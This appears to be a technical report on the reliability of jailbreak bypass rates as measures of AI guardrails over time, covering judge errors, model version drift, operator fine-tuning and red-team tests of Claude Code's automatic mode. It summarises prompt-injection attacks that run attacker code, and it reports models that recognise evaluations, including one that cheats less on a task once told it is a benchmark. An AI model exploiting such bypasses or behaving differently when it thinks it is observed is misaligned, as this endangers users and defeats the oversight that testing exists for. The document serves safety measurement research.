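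Small details of the scoring can matter as well. Under the written rules, a refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets a specificity score $s$ and a convincingness score $c$, each from 1 to 5, which combine into

$$\text{score} = \frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The study counts a reply as a successful bypass if its score is above 0.5. A reply that gets 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count. If a later version of the test used "at least 0.5" instead, these replies would count, and the reported bypass rate could rise without any change in the model, the prompts or the judge's ratings.

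### Verdicts that change from one run to the next

Most judges are language models, so their verdicts can vary randomly too. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined open-source safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Identical runs could then produce different verdicts on replies near the boundary between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single reply over 20 runs.

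Setting a judge's temperature to zero made its verdicts on the same reply more consistent, but some still changed. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, judges gave differing verdicts on one or two of seven borderline replies, even when Tamba forced them to choose the most likely token. Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature, so testers who use them as judges can't apply this partial fix.

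Tamba's seven replies were borderline cases, so the results don't show how often verdicts on typical replies change. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Whether these flips matter depends on how the tester uses the verdicts. Suppose 20 replies in a test of 1,000 are borderline, each with an even chance of being flagged. The total would typically vary by about two replies from run to run, which changes the bypass rate by about 0.2 percentage points. But a single flip could decide whether a release goes ahead if it requires passing every item.

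Random errors also tend to average out in comparisons. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of flattery by language models, had a judge score 30 replies five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread between scores for the same reply rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1. But the judge's average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of flattery at all three temperatures. The replies were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels. Borderline jailbreak replies would be a harder test.

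### What happens when a jailbreak must pass ten checks

Averaging verdicts reduces random judge errors, but requiring every verdict to agree can magnify them. Monteuuis and colleagues applied such a rule by requiring a jailbreak to pass ten checks instead of one, and found that measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one attack fell from 96% to 80%. Their experiments covered four attacks, five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the judge Llama Guard.

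The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. Under the ten-check rule, the rate for a multi-turn attack called Crescendo was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the difference between one check and ten disappeared in every configuration, so Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge.

Monteuuis and colleagues think the single-check rates are inflated by replies that the judge flagged only by chance. Some of the rates probably are, but the ten-check rule can also exclude real bypasses. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will flag that reply in all ten checks only 35% of the time. If the true bypass rate were 86%, the ten-check rate would then be 30%, close to the 32% they measured. A judge that randomly missed real bypasses in 10% of checks could therefore explain almost the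 whole drop from the single-check rate to the ten-check rate.

A majority vote removes randomness from verdicts better than the ten-check rule does. The same judge would flag the harmful reply in at least six of ten checks 99.8% of the time. The ten-check rule is useful for finding jailbreaks that work very dependably, but the rate it produces is not a corrected version of the one-shot rate.

The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain. When Monteuuis and colleagues discuss variation between runs, they describe a test set of only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. However, an appendix calculates margins of error for 1,000 prompts. The order of the attacks stayed the same whether they used one check or ten, which is somewhat reassuring for comparisons made with the same judge and settings.

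Collecting more verdicts within one evaluation can average out the judge's randomness, but it can't correct for a lasting change in the judge, such as an update or a new default temperature.

### Prompts that don't break the policy

Even with a perfect judge, the measured bypass rate can be misleading if the test prompts don't ask for anything prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, including the one about adult dating apps. The comparison's designers had written ten prompts for each of 16 categories of use that major AI providers prohibit. They reported that jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities.

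Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two would clearly be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. The high rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the guardrails work. Some categories had rates of 80% to 94% even without a jailbreak, which should have been a warning that many of the prompts were harmless.

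A test can also start counting permitted responses as bypasses when the provider's policy changes. Suppose a provider starts allowing violent scenes in fiction that it used to prohibit. If the tester keeps the old prompts and scoring rules, the measured bypass rate will rise as the model starts to follow the new policy. Removing the outdated prompts makes the latest result meaningful, but the tester must recalculate the earlier rates without those prompts before comparing them with the latest one.

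A change in the mix of prompts can also create an apparent trend. If a system's bypass rate is 2% for one topic and 20% for another, an equal mix gives an overall rate of 11%. A later test with 80% of its prompts on the first topic would give 5.6%, even if neither topic's rate had changed. Reporting a separate rate for each topic would show this.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of bypass rates meaningful. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. Comparing a best-of-50 rate with a one-shot rate fails this condition, much like comparing two-year survival on one medicine with three-year survival on another. The second, "measurement validity", requires each measured rate to estimate its underlying quantity accurately. Unsuitable prompts or judge errors can make a comparison fail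 this condition.

A monthly series has to define the requests, the attacks and the number of tries in the same way each month. The prompts also have to match the policy and the judge has to be accurate enough, which is a demanding standard if the tester takes it literally.

### When judge errors cancel out

Supporters of continuous evaluation have a good reply to much of this. A developer who wants to know whether an update weakened the guardrails needs the change in the bypass rate more than its exact level. If the judge's error rates are the same in both evaluations, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

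$$\text{observed change} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true change}$$

Subtracting one observed rate from the other largely cancels the false alarms that inflated both. If the judge flags 90% of bypasses and 3% of harmless replies, a true rise of one percentage point appears as a rise of 0.87 points. The direction of the change is right whenever the judge flags bypasses more often than harmless replies, and its size is nearly right if the judge is accurate.

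Percentage changes are less reliable. If the true rate in the earlier example halved from 2.3% to 1.15%, the observed rate would fall only from 5.0% to 4.0%, a reduction of one fifth. A tester who reports a relative improvement can therefore be badly wrong even if the judge stays the same. The subtraction also doesn't work for best-of-k rates, because false alarms accumulate over the tries and can push the rate so close to 100% that it can hardly rise further.

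The more important assumption is that the judge's error rates stay constant. They will change if the provider updates the judge, and they can change even if the tester keeps the same judge, because a new version of the tested system may write differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

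Suppose an update makes a chatbot's replies more cautious in tone but no less harmful, and as a result the judge flags only 66% of harmful replies, down from 90%. If 10% of replies are harmful both before and after the update, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies each time, the observed rate of harmful replies falls from 11.7% to 9.3%. The developer would see an improvement that comes entirely from the change in tone.

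A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their bypass rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true bypass rate of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of bypasses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the observed rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of bypasses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, so the observed rate is 60%.

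Real comparisons have reversed for similar reasons. In an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the same jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. If these had been two versions of one product, the choice of judge would have determined whether the newer one looked safer.

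The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same between tests is most reasonable when the system changes only slightly, for example when a developer adjusts the threshold of an input filter. It is weakest after a new model release, which is when people most want to know whether the bypass rate has changed. The tester then needs to estimate the judge's error rates against human labels separately for the old and new models. Using the same version of the judge for both models keeps judge updates from affecting the comparison, but the judge may still make different errors on different writing styles.

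### Models that recognise a test

Even with fixed prompts and a perfect judge, a test may not measure the same thing each time if a newer model is better at recognising tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025; not the Nguyen of the refusal-phrase study) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, and they correctly identified current safety tests as tests.

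Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In earlier tests by the institute, reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who only reads the replies could wrongly conclude that recognition had become rarer. The 96% and 80% figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

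These figures come from alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They are not bypass rates, and they don't show that the model would have behaved differently outside the test. A model could suspect every time that it is being tested and still refuse harmful requests for the same reasons it does in ordinary use.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. They come from a single task designed to tempt the model to cheat, and cheating on a task is not the same as answering a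 prohibited request.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six made the safe decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Results shifted substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model that recognises a test but misunderstands its purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

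A measured bypass rate is more likely to apply to real attacks if the test closely resembles them. If an attacker copies a published jailbreak word for word, the model receives the same text as in the test, including any signs that it is a test, so the measured rate should apply to that attacker. This is less certain for attacks spread over a long conversation or hidden in a company's real documents, because a laboratory imitation may lack details that make the real situation convincing.

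Recognition could also distort a series of bypass rates. If models refused more often when they recognised a test, and each new model recognised more of the fixed test set, the measured rate would fall with each version even if the rate in real use stayed the same. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and production directly. Doing the same for jailbreaks would be harder, because the developer would first have to find the real attempts among ordinary traffic, and would be most likely to miss those that got past the guardrails.

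## Whether the deployed system stays the one that was tested

Even an accurate bypass rate goes out of date if the system changes after the test. Systems change in three ways, and different people know about each:

- The provider releases a new version under a new name, which everyone can see.
- The provider changes the model behind an existing name, and customers may not find out.
- The operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model, changes the configuration. It might edit the system prompt, adjust a filter, switch off step-by-step reasoning or train the model further on its own data. The provider and the certifier may not find out.

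### New versions are not steadily safer

Three studies that followed model families over several releases did not find that each new version was at least as safe as the last. A customer therefore cannot assume that an old certificate gives a cautious estimate of a new version's safety.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with the same 726 adversarial prompts. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. People rated how harmful each reply was, and the table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

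| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

OpenAI's overall rate rose because the rate for prompts with images tripled from 9% to 27%, even though the rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused outright less often. The test set contained no benign requests, so it can't show whether false refusals also fell.

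Seventeen people rated the earlier models' replies and twelve rated the later ones. A stricter second group would have raised all four rates, but two rose and two fell, so a general change in strictness can't explain the whole pattern. The sizes of the changes are less certain. The table uses the rates in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives lower first-round rates for GPT-4o (4% to 7%) and Claude (under 3%), which would make their rises larger. The main text also puts Qwen VL Plus at about 34%, which would mean Qwen did not improve.

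*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra used an automated search to look for jailbreaks against each generation separately, keeping and varying the attacks that worked best. The first two rows of the table show results for the attacks the search kept, and the third shows results for plain harmful requests.

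| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Replies that did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Bypass rate for plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The first version of the paper reported the second row as the attack success rate. In November 2026 Mitra corrected this by counting only replies that the judge also rated harmful, which cut the rates by at least half. The order of the generations stayed the same, with Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least.

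Mitra ran the search three times per generation, and every run against Gemma 3 had a higher bypass rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because chance alone would separate two equally safe models this cleanly 10% of the time. Six results can be split between two models, three each, in 20 ways, and two of those splits put the three highest together. The judge is another weakness, because a larger model confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" labels it checked.

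Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this redesign disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images, so the redesign doesn't necessarily lead to a high bypass rate. Gemma 4 was not safer than earlier generations on every topic. Its bypass rate for cybercrime was 2%, down from 83% for Gemma 3, but its rate for misinformation was still 53%, compared with 17% for Gemma 2.

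Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, used three automated jailbreak methods on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks better than the versions immediately before and after it. The newest GPT-4o they tested was generally more resistant than earlier GPT-4o versions. The newest 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter one was easier to jailbreak than earlier versions.

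The three studies refute only the idea that one version's result carries over to the next, and supporters of certification already accept that each version needs its own certificate. When a new version is released under a new name, the certifier knows exactly when to test.

But the certifier can't just rerun the old attacks. When Mitra replayed attacks developed against other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% of them produced harmful replies. A certifier who reused attacks developed against Gemma 2 would have seen the bypass rate fall from 19% on Gemma 2 to below 7% on Gemma 3, even though attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time.

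### Changes behind an unchanged name

Businesses usually access a provider's models through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive replies. Each request names a model. Some names refer to one fixed version, and others to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, describe a system that changed while its name stayed the same. They studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories, which is a different problem from guardrail bypasses. Another model played a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations, and a judge scored negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

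They compared their own results from early October 2025 with those of an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, from mid-August. Both tests accessed ChatGPT-5 through the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", and the comparison used the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October it showed more positive than negative.

A change in the model or the software around it is a more likely cause of the reversal than a difference between the two test set-ups, because GPT-4o, which both tests also covered, scored about the same each time. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to the version "currently used in ChatGPT". Customers therefore had notice that the model could change, but they couldn't tell from the name when it had.

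OpenAI described a similar case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality. This case also concerned behaviour other than bypasses. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

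Concern about such changes goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan reports that they found large changes on several tasks, most of which had little to do with guardrails.

Liu and colleagues detected a change of this kind by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024. The models did classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with some of the inputs altered to mislead them. GPT-3.5's scores shifted abruptly between 12 and 19 February. The reason, according to OpenAI's release notes, was that OpenAI had switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one on 16 February. GPT-4's scores barely moved over the same period.

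The weekly tests did not include jailbreaks, so they don't show how the switch affected the bypass rate. The separate jailbreak tests suggest the switch could have changed it. The switch skipped the November 2023 version, the most resistant of the three, so customers who used the undated name never received that version.

This shows that providers can substantially change a model's behaviour without renaming it, but it is only indirect evidence that bypass rates also change. An update that makes a model more agreeable could plausibly make it less likely to refuse too, though this would need testing.

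### Version pinning and its limits

A customer can avoid many of these surprises by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of the latest one. The model then changes only when the customer chooses a new version or the provider retires the old one. A certifier needs changes to be announced, and with pinning, most of them are.

Pinning a model version isn't always possible, though. Developers can request a dated version through the API, but users of the ChatGPT website can't. A name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest" is meant to follow the website's current model, so pinning it would defeat its purpose.

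The system around a pinned model can also change. Kirgis and colleagues list several things that can differ while the underlying model stays the same, including the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the precision of the stored weights. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might redirect sensitive conversations to a different model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it did the same with API requests.

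In their tests of GPT-4o, negative behaviour scored 12.7 per turn through the API but 7.4 on the chat website, and the website's version suggested outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI presents the two as the same model. A pinned API version could therefore pass or fail a test for reasons that don't apply to the website.

Pinning a model version also preserves its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected only 54% of forbidden questions in plain form, while the November version rejected more. A customer who had pinned the June version to keep its certificate valid would have kept the weaker guardrails.

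Customers also have to trust the provider to keep the pinned version fixed, because they can't inspect the model behind an API. An operator that runs an open-weight model can check for itself that the file is identical to the one the certifier tested.

### When the operator changes the configuration

An operator can weaken guardrails without meaning to. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small open-weight models to get better at mathematics or programming. They measured 15 aspects of the models' behaviour before and after, including refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks.

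Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, shifted the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for producing correct answers, shifted them by 1.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning improved the scores about as often as it worsened them, so an operator can't assume that training on harmless material leaves the guardrails intact, or predict whether it will strengthen or weaken them.

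In a test on two of the models, a penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the average shift caused by supervised fine-tuning from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty also undid some of the improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, whether good or bad.

### A date that changes every day

Many open-weight models come with a template that inserts the current date into the system prompt, so part of the configuration changes every day without anyone deciding to change it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested whether the date affects the results of evaluations, including jailbreak tests.

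One experiment started with 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. Rerunning them with the same date and settings produced exactly the same replies for all 786. When only the date was changed, to each of eight random dates between 2024 and 2026, between 15% and 32% of the jailbreaks failed, depending on the date.

Zahran and colleagues selected prompts that had worked on 26 April, so changing the date could only turn successes into failures. Prompts that had failed on 26 April might have succeeded on another date, but they were not in the set. The result therefore doesn't mean that the date lowered the model's bypass rate by up to 32%.

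Suppose a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks and 400 succeed. When the tester reruns all 1,000 at a later date, 100 of those 400 fail and 100 of the other 600 succeed, so the bypass rate is still 40%. A tester who reran only the original 400 successes would report that a quarter had stopped working.

The rest of the study fits this explanation. Over half of the 786 jailbreaks failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them, so most of the failures came from borderline prompts. Zahran and colleagues also tested 100 safe requests that they had not selected based on their results, and none of the plausible dates significantly changed any of the six models' false refusal rates.

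The same thing happened on ordinary benchmarks. Changing one plausible date to another typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of the answers, about as many as changing the batch size did.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date during a test and reporting it. None of the 11 widely used evaluation programs they examined fixes it by default. Fixing the date makes a test repeatable, but a product will run on many dates, so a certifier should also test a range of them. The date is therefore more like a random setting to vary within one evaluation than a change that requires a new evaluation every day.

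A developer who tests a fix by rerunning saved jailbreaks that once succeeded could easily misread the results. If 20% of the jailbreaks fail after an update, the change of date alone might be the cause. To check, the developer can run the old and new versions with the same date, or rerun the whole original test instead of only the successes.

### Measuring drift with a null test

To tell whether a system has changed, a tester needs to know how much its results vary when it hasn't. Kaplan's drift instrument, published in October 2026, measures this variation directly. The two sets of questions described earlier test whether a model turns down opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task requires ("self-interest") and whether it accepts being stopped or modified ("oversight"). A third set, of 35 harmful requests, is the closest to a bypass test. Another language model sorts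 the replies, and the main score is the share that are acceptable.

The first step is a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged system. Kaplan put every question to each of 40 combinations of model and settings twice. The self-interest scores from the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points. Two of the 40 differences appeared statistically significant at the 5% level, as many as chance should produce. A tester who treated every three-point change as drift would therefore raise many false alarms.

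The size of this random variation determines the smallest real change that a test can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change with a test at the 5% level, the change has to be about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\times\text{standard error} = 2.8\times\text{standard error}$$

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a real change from 50% to 80%. The smallest change Kaplan's self-interest test could detect was about three points in the most consistent model and up to 11 in a more variable one. For the harmful-request test, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a serious weakening of the guardrails could go unnoticed.

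Next, Kaplan checked that the instrument responds to real changes. Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows how far the self-interest score fell, in percentage points.

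| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it looked almost unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, its score fell steadily as the harmful share grew. Measurements of its internal activity had also shifted most of the way by the time 75% of the answers were harmful. The training had therefore changed the model, but reasoning had kept most of the change out of its answers.

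A little reasoning was enough to prevent most of the fall. In a separate run, at the 75% mark, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and five points when the model reasoned for at most 256 tokens. The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, because it rarely reasoned its way to an unacceptable position and then gave an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

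Operators often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save time and money. A certificate based on tests with reasoning on wouldn't cover the cheaper setting, even though the model's weights are the same.

When a test shows no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. For Qwen at the 75% mark with reasoning on, the true change was probably within three points of zero. For Qwen at the 25% mark with reasoning off, the test was too small to rule out a fall of five points. Reporting such a bound would improve most monthly bypass tests, because without it readers can't tell whether a flat line means that the guardrails are stable or that the test is too weak to detect a change.

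In the harmful-request test, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and they rest on 35 requests, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The direction agrees with earlier research, which found that operators can weaken a model's refusals even by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

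Kaplan tested two small open-weight models and caused the drift deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often providers' updates cause drift, how large that drift is, or whether reasoning hides changes as well in much larger models. The null test compared samples taken under the same conditions, but Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores could differ by up to about three points between servers. A tester monitoring a deployed system should therefore run the null test across different servers and dates, or ordinary variation will look like drift.

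### Retesting after changes or on a schedule

Retesting after every known change would work well for new named versions. It would also cover the operator's own changes, if the rule includes changes to reasoning settings and fine-tuning. For these changes it would usually work better than retesting on a schedule, because the operator can test the new configuration before anyone uses it.

The rule can't catch unannounced changes. An operator using "gpt-5-chat-latest" in September 2025, for example, would not have seen a new name. The EU requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but this requirement has the same weakness in practice if the provider of a high-risk product doesn't know that its supplier has replaced the model. Scheduled tests can catch such a change only if it is large enough and lasts long enough.

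Suppose a system has a bypass rate of 5% and the operator tests it every week with 1,000 independent requests. By Kaplan's 80% standard, the test would detect a rise to about 8%, but would usually miss a rise to 6%. The test can also only detect a change that is in place when it runs. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. A weekly test at a random time would have had about a 43% chance of falling within those three days, and a monthly test about a 10% chance.

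Testing more often costs more, but the frequent tests don't have to be full jailbreak evaluations. Liu and colleagues detected the February 2024 switch with weekly tests that used simple classification questions, which are cheap to run and easy to score. An operator could run a similar test every day and start a full bypass evaluation when the results change by more than the null test would predict. The daily test would miss an update that affected only the guardrails, so the operator would still need to run the full evaluation from time to time, even when the daily results looked normal.

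## New attacks, and measuring the effort a bypass takes

A daily test that always sends the same prompts can detect changes in a system but not in attackers' methods. Attackers drop the approaches that fail and try others, so a fixed test set resembles real attacks less over time.

Developers also learn from known prompts. Suppose a set of 500 jailbreaks produces 100 bypasses, a rate of 20%. The developer trains the model to refuse 90 of the 100 successful prompts, and the rate falls to 2%. An attacker who rewords the same jailbreaks might still succeed nearly 20% of the time, in which case the lower rate would show only that the developer had patched those 90 prompts.

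Providers patch widely circulated jailbreaks, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The researchers therefore expected word-for-word copies of published prompts to work less well, so they built new prompts from the same techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. To find out whether a fix also stops close variants, a tester needs attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

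Apollo Research, a safety company, ran a test of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the agent's automatic mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

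The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. But Apollo could compare the two classifiers only on attacks for which it had results from the old one. Those attacks weren't designed to defeat the new classifier, so an attacker who adapts to it would be a harder test.

### Claude Code: no successes in 720 runs, then three in five

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on the software versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode.

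On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, published a very different result in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). Rehberger's attack, built specifically for Claude Code with Opus 5 in automatic mode, ran the attacker's code on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of attempts, though Rehberger calls the sample small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a commentary on the attack, reports three successes in five runs for the main version.

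Five runs are too few to estimate the attack's success rate, because three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at 95% confidence. The three successes do show that the attack works and that its success was not a rare accident, but not how often Claude Code's users encounter such an attack or how many other attacks would work.

The 720 clean runs support an upper bound on the bypass rate of 0.4% to 4.1%, depending on how closely the ten runs of a scenario agree. The bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well they carried over to newer ones. Mitra's replayed attacks on Gemma 3 showed that such a test can badly underestimate the success of attacks developed for the model itself.

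The test also provides little evidence about automatic mode, because the attacks rarely succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a classifier to stop them. When Trajectory Labs switched off the permission checks, the attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average, or two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. In the same scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review.

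Both results can be correct. Suppose that only one in 10,000 possible scenarios can work against the system, and that it succeeds 70% of the time. The average success rate over all scenarios is then 0.007%, and a random sample of 72 has a 99.3% chance of containing none that work. An attacker who finds a working scenario can still use it repeatedly. The tests also differed in that Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and counted different harms, and Anthropic may have changed the software between July and late August.

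Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to the commentary, the company said users should rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its outgoing network traffic. Rehberger also recommends isolation and monitoring. This advice is sensible, but it means the zero in the published test doesn't measure the layer users are supposed to depend on.

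Anthropic's main argument for automatic mode is that people are worse than the classifier at stopping dangerous commands. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. Rehberger's attack doesn't refute this argument, because the classifier can be much better than a distracted user and still fail against someone who has studied it.

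### Single prompts and longer conversations

Attackers can also adapt within a conversation, for example by rephrasing a request after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt tests with multi-turn tests, in which the attacker responds to the model's replies. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and could benefit from results that make AI models look vulnerable.

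The tests covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. The table shows the bypass rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
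| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

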